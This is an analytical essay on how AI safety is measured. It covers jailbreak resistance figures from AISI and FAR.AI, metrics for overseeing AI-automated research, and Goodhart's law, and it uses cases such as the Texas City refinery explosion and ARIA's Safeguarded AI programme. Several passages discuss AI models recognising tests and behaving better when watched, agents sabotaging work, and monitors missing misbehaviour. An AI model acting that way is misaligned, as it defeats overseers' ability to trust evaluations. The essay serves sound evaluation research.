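$$0.6\times0.4^2+0.4\times0.6^2=0.24,\qquad 0.9\times0.1^2+0.1\times0.9^2=0.09.$$

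A developer who used the Brier score to measure calibration would report a large improvement, all of which came from the second model answering more questions correctly.

An evaluator can try to subtract the part of a safety score that capability explains. Suppose that, across many models, the average safety score is $20+0.6c$, where $c$ is the capability score. Last year's model had $c=40$ and a safety score of 46, two points above the average for its capability. This year's model has $c=70$ and a safety score of 65, three points above. The safety score rose by 19 points, but 18 of them would be expected from the rise in capability, so at most one point can be credited to safety work.

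Subtracting the part of a safety score that a model's general ability predicts can understate the effect of safety work. If the companies with the most capable models also spend the most on safety, the subtraction removes improvements that resulted from that spending. A high correlation between ability and a benchmark's scores is a reason to doubt the benchmark and look for a better comparison, such as one model before and after safety training, but it does not prove that the benchmark measures only ability.

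The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares models' results on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with how well they resisted attacks from a public competition. Differences in GPQA results accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance ($R^2=0.097$). AISI concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort developers put into them.

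### Hours to break a safeguard

The 40-fold rise in jailbreak time mentioned earlier comes from comparing two models, both released in 2024–25, that AISI does not name. Finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took 10 minutes of expert time on the earlier model and more than seven hours on the later one. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well, on 98% and 89% of requests respectively.

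If each figure comes from a single search, the ratio is very uncertain. Assume again that the chance of success is the same in every hour. With one success on each side, the 95% interval for the ratio of the true averages extends from the observed ratio divided by 39 to the observed ratio multiplied by 39:

$$\frac{42}{39}\approx1.1\quad\text{to}\quad 42\times39\approx1{,}600.$$

The times alone barely show an improvement. AISI's second reason to believe there was one is that the earlier model was broken using a publicly known weakness, while the later one required a new attack. "Much harder to break" is a fair summary of that evidence.

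The same tests showed that the improvement was uneven. One model's safeguards took five hours to break for biological misuse but only 10 minutes for another kind of harmful request. An open-weight model's took 20 minutes. A programme that tracked only biological misuse on the best closed models would have reported great progress while other safeguards stayed weak.

In May 2026, AISI's testers needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). That is slightly less than the seven hours for biology, but hacking is a different kind of misuse. The newer figure therefore does not extend the biology series or show whether safety there has improved or worsened.

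FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, measured how much money, rather than time, it took to find a universal jailbreak. It made 1,500 attacks on each of four models, using publicly documented methods, and published the results in July as *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). A universal jailbreak cost about $58 to find on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. On Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI spent over $14,200 without finding any. By the rule of three, no more than about 1 in 500 attacks of this kind would succeed on those two models. Other attacks might succeed more often, and FAR.AI cautions in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that its results show only that the models withstood the attacks it ran.

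In a set of OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5%. Another organisation's tests of Sol yielded no universal jailbreak. Both results for Sol can be right, because the attacks were different and OpenAI gives its figure as evidence about the model's own refusals, which are only one of its layers of protection. If a figure for "jailbreak resistance" is quoted without naming the attacks and the layers, readers can't tell which kind of result it represents.

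### Why more hours are not a measured fall in harm

How much misuse the extra hours prevent depends on how long attackers persist. Suppose half of those remaining give up every two hours. Then 94% would last the 10 minutes needed for the earlier model and 9% would last the seven hours needed for the later one, so successful misuse would fall by about 90%. If half give up every 100 hours, which might describe a well-funded group, successful misuse would fall by only about 5%. AISI did not measure attackers' persistence, and the attackers of most concern for biological weapons are probably the most persistent.

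Once an attacker finds a universal jailbreak, others can also use it until the developer fixes the flaw. Seven hours of work divided among 1,000 users is about 25 seconds each. The speed of the fix may therefore matter as much as the time taken to find the jailbreak, but a test that ends when the jailbreak works doesn't measure how quickly the flaw is fixed.

If an attacker doesn't mind which model they use, the relevant cost is the lowest among all models capable enough for the job, which was $58 in FAR.AI's tests. Raising the cost for the strongest model from $14,200 to $1 million would not change that. The strongest model's cost matters more when that model can do something dangerous that the others can't.

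A model can also comply with a request without giving useful help. The AI Security Institute notes that its compliance test doesn't measure whether the answers were accurate or whether a novice could follow them. As a measure, compliance still does better than most benchmarks on two of the four tests, because it responds to work on safeguards and varies little with general ability. However, it covers only one route to harm at a time, and it is unknown whether it predicts actual misuse.

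### Overseeing AI that does AI research

Jailbreak tests concern people who misuse a model, but they don't cover errors or sabotage by AI systems inside the companies that build them, where AI does a growing share of the work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure from Alphabet that AI was generating half of Google's new code by early 2026. The paper defines the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight the research process needs and how much it gets. Automation could widen the gap by producing more work than people can check, or narrow it by freeing researchers' time and supplying better tools for checking. The paper proposes 14 metrics to find out which is happening.

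| Metric | Data it needs | Who has the data |
|---|---|---|
| AI performance on research tasks | Benchmark results | Companies and outside testers |
| AI alone, people alone, and both together | Trials with skilled researchers | Whoever runs the trial |
| Share of staged sabotage that oversight catches | Tests in a copy of the company's internal systems | Company |
| Misaligned behaviour in tests | Results of tests for sabotage, deception and similar behaviour | Companies and outside testers |
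| Computing power needed for a fixed score | Performance of models at different computing budgets | Companies; outsiders in part |
| Staff views on AI use and productivity | Regular surveys by team and task | Company |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | A survey at each major decision | Company |
| How researchers spend their time | Time-tracking software | Company |
| Defects in AI-made work, by level of review | Records of who made and checked each piece, and of later faults | Company |
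| Attempts by AI to subvert real work | Monitoring logs and incident reports | Company |
| Number of researchers and spread of performance | Staff records | Company; outsiders can estimate numbers |
| Division of computing power among activities | Usage records | Company; outsiders can estimate it |
| Computing as a share of research spending | Accounts | Company |
| What AI may do without human approval | Internal permission lists | Company |

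The defect metric comes closest to measuring the gap. Suppose AI writes 1,000 code changes a month at a company, 5% of them are faulty, and reviewers have time to check 800 thoroughly. The 200 unchecked changes contain about 10 faults. A year later, a better model writes 5,000 changes a month, only 2% are faulty, and reviewers still check 800 as carefully as before. The 4,200 unchecked changes contain about 84 faults, roughly eight times as many. A benchmark of coding errors would have shown only the improvement from 5% to 2%.

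To measure this, the company has to label which work AI produced and follow a random sample of it long enough for faults to appear. Chan and colleagues warn that existing checks may be better at catching human mistakes than AI mistakes.

Several of the other metrics are closer to measures of exposure than of safety. Performance on research tasks and computing's share of spending should rise as automation spreads, so they are not independent of ability, and a change in either does not show that safety has improved or worsened. Comparing progress on safety tasks with progress on other research would be more informative, but most current evaluations cover software engineering.

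The main obstacle is access, because eight of the 14 metrics depend entirely on records or systems inside the company. Chan and colleagues rate benchmark results as barely sensitive and expect companies to publish good ones voluntarily. They expect more reluctance to disclose defects and attempted subversion, which could damage confidence in a company's products, and AI's part in major decisions, which could reveal the company's strategy. So the figures that outsiders can most easily get are the least informative about oversight. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting for four of the metrics: AI's part in high-stakes decisions, attempted subversion, the division of computing power, and computing's share of spending. Under their proposal, the public might see only industry totals. These would protect trade secrets but could also hide one company whose oversight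 had collapsed.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports, based on AISI's pre-release tests, that many of the properties that monitoring AI agents depends on are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

### When a model recognises a test

Testing for misbehaviour assumes that a model acts in a test as it would in use. Chan and colleagues note that the most capable models increasingly recognise tests and adjust their behaviour. Such a model could pass every test, and its results would be a poor guide to how it behaves in use.

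Let $q$ be the share of tests that a model recognises, $t$ its rate of misbehaviour in those tests, and $u$ its rate in the rest, which is also its rate in use. The measured rate is

$$q\,t+(1-q)\,u.$$

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks but never in a test it recognises. If it recognises 90% of tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 0.2%. If its successor recognises 98% and is otherwise identical, the measured rate is 0.04%. The developer would report a fivefold improvement, though both models misbehave equally often in real tasks. Recognising a test is itself an ability, so more capable models will probably do it more often, and their scores will improve even if they are no safer.

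Testers who know $q$ can correct for it by dividing the observed 0.04% by the 2% of tests that go unrecognised, which gives the true rate of 2%. But only 200 out of 10,000 tests would provide any information. Those 200 would contain about four cases of misbehaviour, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%. The correction also works only if testers can tell when a model has recognised a test, which it may do without showing any sign.

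Evidence from real work is less affected by models recognising that they are being tested. Replaying past conversations, as OpenAI did, gives a model fewer clues than an invented scenario would. Records of attempted subversion in a company's real research involve no test, though they include only the attempts that monitors caught. Some situations need artificial tests because nobody should try them for real. For these, developers could publish the score with an estimate of how many tests the model recognised, because a better score is weak evidence of better behaviour if the model also recognised a larger share of the tests.

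### Reading several measures together

Every measure misses something, so it makes sense to use several that miss different things. If a new model does better in a developer's replayed conversations, takes outside experts longer to break, and causes fewer incidents per hour of real work, a single measurement flaw is unlikely to explain all three results. Five benchmarks made of similar prompts would add much less, because one flaw could affect them all.

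Proxy measures of safety can conflict. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's coding tasks. But it was harder to monitor, and if the flags depend on the same kind of monitoring, weaker detection could explain the drop. OpenAI also found improvements in a new set of alignment tests, so some of the drop is probably real, but the flag count alone doesn't show how much.

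A single index would have hidden the disagreement. Suppose a programme scores each of the three properties out of 100, and the scores, which are invented for this example, move in the same directions.

| | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak resistance | 60 | 90 |
| Alignment in tests | 70 | 85 |
| Ease of monitoring | 80 | 50 |
| Average | 70 | 75 |

The average rises by five points while ease of monitoring falls by 30. If monitoring counts for half of the index and the other two scores for a quarter each, the index falls from 72.5 to 68.75. Whether the programme appears to be succeeding therefore depends on the choice of weights, and the measurements can't be used to determine the right ones. Multiplying the three scores and taking the cube root is a common way to penalise uneven results, but that index still rises here, from about 70 to 73.

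People want an index because a minister can't follow 40 separate figures, and a single published number is harder to ignore than a long table. An average is reasonable when its parts measure the same thing, such as several sets of test questions about one kind of misuse. It is unsuitable when a gain on one part can't make up for a loss on another. For example, better resistance to questions about biology doesn't stop an agent from sabotaging an experiment.

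Where two measures describe successive barriers to the same harm, there is a better way to combine them. An agent's misbehaviour goes unnoticed only if the agent misbehaves and the monitors miss it, so the two rates multiply. If misbehaviour falls from 2 to 1 per 10,000 tasks while the share that monitors miss rises from 10% to 40%, then

$$\frac{2}{10{,}000}\times0.10=\frac{2}{100{,}000},\qquad \frac{1}{10{,}000}\times0.40=\frac{4}{100{,}000}.$$

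If an AI agent misbehaves half as often but its monitors miss four times as large a share of the misbehaviour, the amount that goes unnoticed doubles. Calculating this amount requires the actual rate of misbehaviour, so a programme would first have to estimate how much the monitors miss. For measures that cannot be combined in this way, the programme can set a minimum for each in advance and investigate whenever one falls below its minimum, even if the others are doing well.

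## How a fixed measure comes to track the wrong quantity

A programme can meet the minimum it set for every measure and still fail to notice that the danger is growing. The measures may never have covered the main risk. People or AI systems may have learned to improve a number without improving what it stands for. A measure may have reached its ceiling, where it can't register further differences. Or there may have been a risk shift, a change in which systems, people or routes to harm contribute most to the total risk. A risk shift can make a measure misleading without any gaming, even when the programme is doing its job well.

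The right fix depends on why the measure came to track the wrong quantity. Replacing leaked test questions, for example, helps against gaming but does nothing if the danger has moved from chatbots to agents.

### Injury rates at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City pumped flammable liquid into a tower for over three hours without letting any out. The tower overflowed, and the resulting vapour cloud exploded, killing 15 people. Eight months earlier, the site's managers had told BP's visiting head of refining that the refinery's injury rate was the "best ever", according to the CSB, the federal board that investigates chemical accidents.

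An injury rate counts recordable injuries per 100 full-time workers a year. Most of these injuries come from ordinary accidents such as falls. Explosions come from leaks, corrosion and excess pressure, which engineers treat separately as process safety. Explosions are so rare that the risk of one can grow at a refinery for years without affecting its injury rate. BP's version of the rate also counted a death the same as any other injury.

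The refinery had better indicators of process safety, and they showed that it was declining. Incidents in which equipment failed to contain its contents rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. The share of process safety repairs and other actions completed fell from 95% to 79% over the same period. The site's process safety manager said the completion rate had been falling since 2003, when the company removed it from the bonus formula. Personal safety measures still counted towards bonuses.

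BP's vice-president for health and safety in refining told the CSB that executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but held back because injury rates had improved. Government inspectors also relied on injury rates, concentrating on sites where they were high, which left less attention for rare catastrophes.

After the explosion, the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), chaired by former Secretary of State James Baker, examined BP's five American refineries. It found that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign of acceptable process safety, and that this had created "a false sense of confidence". The panel's terms of reference excluded the causes of the explosion, but the CSB investigated them and listed budget cuts, worn equipment and exhausted operators as well as the reliance on injury rates. Better indicators might not have prevented the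 disaster if BP had still refused to pay for repairs.

Like BP, companies in the industry typically relied on personal injuries to measure safety at the time, according to CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (2025), and a standard set of process safety indicators appeared only in 2010. An AI company would make the same mistake if it took a falling rate of rude replies as evidence that its agents would not sabotage anything.

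### When people aim at the measure

Underreporting may also have lowered the Texas City injury rate. The refinery's safety plan for 2005 noted that the site was not reporting all incidents "in fear of consequences". Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, described this kind of pressure in the 1970s. Campbell's law holds that the more people rely on a social indicator to make decisions, the more others will be tempted to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it was meant to monitor. Campbell gave the example of school tests, which can be a fair guide to what pupils know under ordinary teaching. Once teachers teach to the test, the scores become a poorer guide and the teaching suffers.

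Charles Goodhart, a British economist, made a related observation about monetary policy in 1975. He wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", which is the original form of Goodhart's law. It concerns the link between a measure and a goal, whereas Campbell was also concerned with damage to the activity being measured.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways the link between a measure and the quantity it is meant to track can break, only one of which requires anyone to cheat.

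*Regressional Goodhart* is closely related to regression to the mean. Picking the highest score on an imperfect measure partly selects for luck and other irrelevant factors. Suppose a developer tests ten versions of a safeguard, each on a fresh sample of 100 harmful requests, and releases the version with the best score. If every version really refuses 90% of harmful requests, the winner will still score about 94 on average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball coach who picks players by height alone, although the tallest candidates will usually not be the best players. This variant is the easiest to correct, because the developer can discount the winning score or test the winner again on new requests.

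*Extremal Goodhart* occurs when a relationship that holds over the ordinary range breaks down at extreme values. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind gauges that read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for. An AI company might measure the share of its agents' misbehaviour that automatic monitors flag. Making the monitors more sensitive helps at first. But if they send reviewers 10,000 alarms a day, the reviewers will no longer read them, and the company may stop less misbehaviour than before even though its monitors flag more.

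*Causal Goodhart* occurs when someone acts on a measure that is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it. Careful companies may tend to publish long safety reports. If a regulator then requires every company to publish 200 pages, the reports will get longer without making the models safer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from training. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so an automatic grader may learn to reward length. A model trained to score well with that grader will write longer answers that are no better.

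*Adversarial Goodhart* requires another party with goals of its own. In a popular but possibly untrue story from colonial India, the British paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward. A developer who trains a model to refuse the exact 100 requests on an institute's test does something similar. AI systems may also game a measure themselves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) left this variant out of its results because the models it studied were too weak to manipulate a measure deliberately. The most capable models now recognise many tests, so that assumption is no longer safe.

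*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) separates a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it makes things worse. The paper proves that the outcome depends on the gap between the measure and the goal, especially on how often that gap is very large. A safety score with many small errors may therefore just stop being informative as developers optimise it, while one with a few enormous errors is more dangerous because hard optimisation tends to find them.

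### Full marks

A measure can also stop distinguishing between models once they all do well on it. Suppose one model fails to refuse 1% of the requests it should refuse in the long run, and another fails on 0.1%. On a safety test of 100 such requests, the first model has about a 37% chance of a perfect score and the second about a 90% chance, so there is about a one-in-three chance that both get perfect scores. If the test stays the same, a developer who makes the first model ten times safer may see no change in its score.

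FAR.AI's leaderboard came close to this. Its attacks found no universal jailbreak on two of the four models, so the result distinguishes those two from the weaker models but can't show which of the two is stronger.

Ceilings are more worrying in tests of dangerous abilities. If a model already answers every question about hacking correctly, its successor can't score any higher, even if it can carry out a whole attack unaided. The scores would level off, and a hurried reader could conclude that the danger had stopped growing. Operators at the Texas City refinery had a similar problem because the gauge on the tower covered only the bottom section. When the liquid was 158 feet deep, the control screen showed 7.9 feet.

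### A model with two routes to harm

In a model with invented numbers, AI can cause harm by two routes. Misuse of chatbots accounts for 80 points of risk and autonomous agents for 20. A programme sets out to reduce the total of 100. It develops better chatbot safeguards, which halve the harm per session. Chatbot use stays level, so the risk from misuse falls to 40. Meanwhile, the use of agents grows fivefold and each hour of their work remains as dangerous as before, so the risk from agents rises from 20 to 100.

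The programme tracks its progress with an index that multiplies each year's rates of harm by the first year's amounts of use, so that the figures stay comparable.

| | Start | Now, with the programme | Now, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of chatbots | 80 | 40 | 80 |
| Autonomous agents | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| Actual risk | 100 | 140 | 180 |
| Fixed index | 100 | 60 | 100 |

The index shows a 40% improvement, but actual risk has risen by 40%, from 100 to 140. Without the programme it would have been 180, so the programme prevented a further rise of 40 points. All three findings come from the same data, and nobody has manipulated the measure. The programme's staff measured the harm per session correctly, and their safeguards work.

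To write this in general, let $w_{i,t}$ be the exposure on route $i$ at time $t$, and let $h_{i,t}$ be the harm per unit of use. Actual risk uses current weights, and the index uses the weights from the start:

$$R_t=\sum_i w_{i,t}\,h_{i,t},\qquad I_t=\sum_i w_{i,0}\,h_{i,t}.$$

The difference between them is

$$R_t-I_t=\sum_i (w_{i,t}-w_{i,0})\,h_{i,t},$$

which in the example is $(80-80)\times0.5+(100-20)\times1=80$ points. The index becomes misleading fastest when use grows on a route where the harm per unit is high. If $h^{*}_{i,t}$ is what the harm per unit would have been without the programme, and the programme doesn't affect how much people use AI, its impact is

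$$\sum_i w_{i,t}\,(h^{*}_{i,t}-h_{i,t})=80\times(1-0.5)+100\times(1-1)=40.$$

The fixed index does answer a sensible question, namely how much safer AI would have become if people had gone on using it as they did at the start. Economists ask a similar question when they price last year's shopping basket at this year's prices. With today's pattern of use, the improvement is smaller. The risk is 140 instead of 180, a fall of 22%. The two effects multiply to give the total change:

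$$\frac{140}{100}=\frac{180}{100}\times\frac{140}{180}.$$

Growth in use raised the risk by 80%, and the safeguards then took 22% off the result.

A programme that measured only chatbots would be in a worse position. That would have been a reasonable choice for a small team at the start, when chatbots accounted for 80% of the risk, but they now account for only 29%. A measure that a risk shift has made outdated may have been the best available when it was chosen, whereas the injury rate at Texas City was a poor measure of explosion risk from the beginning. Some real goals in AI safety have also become outdated as circumstances changed, including thresholds based on training compute and the original plan for ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme.

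The fixed index can also lead the programme to choose the wrong project. Suppose next year's budget would pay either for halving chatbot misuse again, from 40 to 20, or for cutting the risk from agents by a quarter, from 100 to 75. The agent work would remove 25 points of actual risk, compared with 20 for the chatbot work. But under the old weights, the agent work would lower the index only from 60 to 55, while the chatbot work would lower it to 40. A director whose reputation depends on the index therefore has a strong reason to choose the chatbot work, even though it would remove less risk.

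### Does a risk shift mean that the goal should change?

It is tempting to conclude that a programme which kept its old goal after a risk shift got it wrong. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The weights really changed.
2. The programme could have known.
3. It could have moved its effort.
4. Moving the effort would have done more good than finishing the old task.

If only the first is true, the fixed index misleads its readers, but the programme may still have been right to carry on.

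The first premise relies on weights that nobody observes directly. In the model, the risk from agents rises to 100 by assumption, but in practice evaluators would have to estimate it from incident reports, whose number also depends on how hard investigators look. A rough estimate may still be enough. In the model, actual risk exceeds its starting level once the risk from agents passes 60, so if plausible estimates run from 70 to 300, actual risk has risen whichever is right, but if they run from 30 to 300, the programme can't be sure that it has.

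It is easy to misjudge in hindsight whether a programme could have known that its measure was tracking the wrong quantity, because investigators read the warnings that came before a disaster and seldom read those at places where no disaster followed. At the Texas City refinery, a consultant's survey of 1,080 employees in late 2004 found an exceptional fear of catastrophe, and a plan dated eight days before the explosion included a warning that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". Suppose one plant in 100 is heading for a disaster, and serious warnings appear at 90% of such plants and at 10% of the rest. Then only about one plant in 12 with serious warnings is heading for a disaster. That chance is ample reason to inspect a plant when lives are at stake, but it is a weaker reason to abandon a three-year research goal, especially if similar warnings arrive every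 few months. A programme that could not have known is not to blame for the past, but it does need to reconsider its goal once it finds out.

Effort may be harder to move than it appears from a budget table. People who are good at breaking chatbot safeguards are not necessarily good at detecting sabotage by agents. Grants may commit money for years, and access agreements with developers may cover one kind of test but not another. If a retrained team works at half its former speed, the cut of 25 points in the example shrinks to about 12, and another round of work on chatbots becomes the better choice. Another programme may also already be working on agents. This objection is strongest in the short run and for existing staff, and much weaker for new posts and grants not yet awarded.

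The last premise has the most serious problem, because the largest risk is not always the one where more work does the most good. The old risk may also be low only because the programme is holding it down. In the model, chatbot misuse stays at 40 as long as somebody keeps repairing the safeguards. If the whole team moves to agents and the safeguards lapse, the risk from chatbots returns to 80 while the risk from agents falls to 75, for a total of 155, compared with 140 before the move. A programme should therefore first set aside the effort needed to keep its earlier gains, then compare what the rest could achieve on each route. It should also count what it loses by stopping early, since a half-built detection method may be useless. If the method needs only another six months, finishing it could be the better choice even after a large shift.

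### The Global Health Security Index

The Global Health Security Index rated how well 195 countries could prevent, detect and respond to disease outbreaks. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit published it in autumn 2019, shortly before COVID-19 appeared. It ranked the United States first, with 83.5 points out of 100, and the United Kingdom second, with 77.9.

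*The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020) compared the index's scores with results in 36 rich countries on 15 May 2020. It ranked the countries on cases, deaths and tests relative to population, and on the share of patients who had recovered, then averaged the four ranks. The United States came 32nd and the United Kingdom 35th. New Zealand, joint 35th in the world on the index, came first. Countries that ranked higher on the index tended to do worse, with a correlation of −0.41 between the two rankings, although Australia and South Korea, both in the index's top ten, came second and third.

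Parts of that comparison are weak. Iceland ranked 35th of 36 on cases because it had tested far more of its people than any other country and so found more cases. The recovery rates are 124% for New Zealand and under 1% for the United Kingdom, and neither can be the true share of patients who recovered. Deaths are a more reliable measure, although countries count those differently too. On deaths alone, the United States ranked 29th and the United Kingdom 33rd, so the two leaders did poorly even without the bad data.

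Other researchers also found that the index predicted little. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* reports a correlation of only 0.31 between the index and deaths per million up to 1 July 2020, with higher scores going with more deaths. The same study found a similar correlation (0.37) for the Joint External Evaluation, another well-known measure of preparedness. The two measures correlated closely with each other (0.82), so checking one against the other in 2019 would have given false reassurance about how well they predicted deaths. A 2022 review of the evidence in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* reports that most published tests had found the index a failure, with higher scores often going with higher mortality.

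The timing of those tests may have mattered a great deal. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, looked at the major countries of the European Union and the United Kingdom at several dates. Early in the pandemic, higher scores went with more deaths per head (a correlation of 0.52). By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 higher scores went with fewer deaths (−0.55). This may be because the virus reached well-connected countries first, before they could use much of what they had prepared. These results come from one group of fairly similar countries and don't justify the ranking of the United States, but they do show that it was premature to judge the index in May 2020.

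The index's builders can also point to their main finding, that no country was fully prepared. The average score was about 40. A country could rank first and still be badly prepared, so people who treated first place as proof of readiness were ignoring that finding. A defender can add that the index mostly describes capacities, such as laboratories and response plans, which a government may have but not use. This is a fair account of what happened in some countries, but if use matters as much as capacity, the index left out a large part of what determines how many people die.

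The fixed weights raise a separate problem. *Impact of pre-COVID-19 epidemic preparedness on the trajectory of the pandemic* lists the weights of the index's 34 indicators, which are grouped into six categories. Resistance to antibiotics and similar drugs makes up 16.1% of the prevention score, about as much as laboratory safety. That may be sensible for an index meant to cover every kind of outbreak, but drug-resistant bacteria had little to do with whether a country could keep out a new virus. *Should policy makers trust composite indices?* notes that the index also left out Taiwan and Hong Kong, two of the best performers by June 2020.

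So the index probably suffered from gaps in coverage and from weights that suited other outbreaks better than this one. Gaming is an unlikely explanation for a first edition, and the average score of 40 was well below the maximum. *Monkeypox Outbreak in Peru* records that the 2021 edition again ranked the United States first, with 75.9 points, and again found every country unprepared. Researchers reached opposite conclusions about the 2019 scores partly because they chose the outcome, the countries and the date after the pandemic had begun. A forecast published with the scores, such as which countries would have the fewest excess deaths after two years of a pandemic, would have given critics and defenders the same test.

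## AI safety goals that events overtook

Rapid progress in AI has undermined several goals of AI safety programmes, though no single event has tested those goals the way the pandemic tested the Global Health Security Index within months of its publication. For each of three cases, this section describes what the people who set the goal assumed, what changed, what the measure continued to show, who noticed, and what they did about it.

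### ARIA's plan to replace testing with proof

Safeguarded AI is a £59 million research programme at ARIA, the British funding agency. As programme director, Dalrymple set out its original plan in *Safeguarded AI* (2024). He argued that finding no problem when testing a model gives little confidence that users won't find one by prompting it differently. He wanted a mathematical guarantee that covered every plausible situation.

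He proposed to get it from a "gatekeeper", an AI system that keeps another AI within agreed limits. For an AI that controls part of an electricity grid, engineers, with AI help, would write a mathematical model of the grid and a safety requirement, such as an upper limit on the chance that the controller hurts someone who would have been safe had it done nothing. Another AI would then search for a proof that the controller meets the limit. A program simple enough for people to verify would check the proof, so nobody would have to trust the AI that found it. The guarantee would still depend on the grid model being right, so people would have to audit the model.

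The plan had three technical areas, and Dalrymple designed each to refute a sceptic.

- **Scaffolding** would refute the claim that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world. Researchers would build a language and tools for writing models and requirements and checking proofs.
- **Machine learning** would refute the claim that provably safe AI couldn't compete. A single team would fine-tune frontier models to write the mathematical models, find the proofs and train the controllers. Its test was a simulated controller with proven safety limits that performed better, and coped better with adverse events, than uncertified ones.
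- **Applications** would refute the claim that nobody would use such systems. The test was an organisation running one in production.

These were good tests because people could observe whether a programme had passed them, and the machine-learning test came with a baseline. ARIA planned to award £18 million to one non-profit organisation for the machine-learning area, and it paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals.

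### Why ARIA cancelled the machine-learning award

A dedicated machine-learning team made sense only if ordinary frontier models would not soon acquire the same skills. By November 2025 Dalrymple thought that many of the capabilities he had meant to fund would arrive "soon by default". In an interview published as ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he said that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he had expected. Measurements by METR, a nonprofit that estimates how long a software task AI can complete, had also exceeded expectations. These measurements mostly concern software, so they were indirect evidence of how well AI could write proofs or model a power grid.

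Nothing in the programme's own measures would have shown a problem. The selection process was on schedule and applications were about to close. The winning team might even have passed its test in 2027, and ARIA could have reported a success that made almost no difference. Let $s$ be the chance that the team succeeds and $d$ the chance that ordinary models can do the job anyway. If the two are independent, the chance that the award makes the difference is

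$$s(1-d).$$

As an invented example, suppose that the team's chance of meeting its target, $s$, stays at 60% while $d$ rises from 20% to 80%. The chance that the award makes the difference then falls from 48% to 12%, and the cost per expected success rises from £37.5 million to £150 million.

Dalrymple noticed the change and concluded that he would probably select none of the applicants, but he said it had not occurred to him that ARIA could abandon the process so close to the deadline. When he mentioned this conclusion to colleagues, ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive.

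This account suggests that ARIA had not set a trigger, which is an observation named in advance that requires a programme to review or change its goals. A suitable trigger might have been ordinary frontier models finding half of the proofs in a fixed set before ARIA made the award. ARIA would then have held a review whether or not anyone raised the idea in conversation. It did stop before spending the £18 million, so it lost only the cost of the early proposals.

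The risk of misuse was part of the original case for a dedicated team, and it remains when other people supply the capability. Dalrymple had warned that the machine-learning work would "substantially facilitate AI misuse", so he wanted a secure organisation whose board could refuse to release the results. If commercial models acquire the same skills by default, that board will have no say over how companies release them.

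### What changed between the two plans

In May 2026 Ammann, by then programme director, set out a second version of the plan in *Safeguarded AI*. Her reasons were that AI had advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

| | 2024 plan | 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Larger aim | Scientific consensus that AI with proven safety limits is a workable route to powerful AI | A society more resilient to AI risks |
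| Use of the £18 million | One team to fine-tune frontier models | More work on tools for writing and checking proofs |
| First applications | Physical systems such as power grids and supply chains | Cybersecurity |
| Test of success | A controller that beats uncertified ones; an organisation using a gatekeeper in production | "Credible proof points" on important systems, and a toolkit that makes them possible |
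| Value at stake | Billions of pounds in total from full deployment | Hundreds of millions of pounds a year |

The economic ambition is about the same. At the Treasury's usual discount rate of 3.5%, £200 million a year for 20 years is worth about £2.8 billion today.

The aim of changing experts' minds became vaguer. Dalrymple thought people believed that the approach would need 30 years of research and would deliver 3% of the economic value of unconstrained AI. A successful programme would change those beliefs to 13 years and 6%, which would be enough to make cooperation rational in his simplified model of international competition. The numbers were speculative, but they gave a baseline and a target for opinion, and a survey could have measured both. Ammann also hopes to change what experts believe is achievable, but gives no figures.

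The new test of success is harder to fail because she doesn't define "credible" and expects the most important applications to come after the programme ends in 2027. She also plans to keep "recalibrating what counts as the new ambitious frontier". That is realistic when AI is changing so fast, but the programme can't miss a target that changes with the frontier unless somebody fixes the target for a set period.

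The cybersecurity projects have a firmer test. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, teams will build software components with machine-checked proofs of their main security properties, in eight-week cycles, and a separate red team will attack each one. An attack could succeed even if the proof is correct, because a proof covers only the threats and assumptions written into it.

### Is the new plan just another bet?

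ARIA abandoned one plan because its forecast of AI progress was wrong, and the new plan depends on another forecast. Ammann acknowledges this, calling the programme "a set of bets about a moving target". She assumes that AI agents can make work on formal proofs much more productive without people having to trust the agents blindly. The argument that ended the machine-learning award could also apply to the new plan, because if AI agents soon write most software, they may build good proof tools without ARIA's help.

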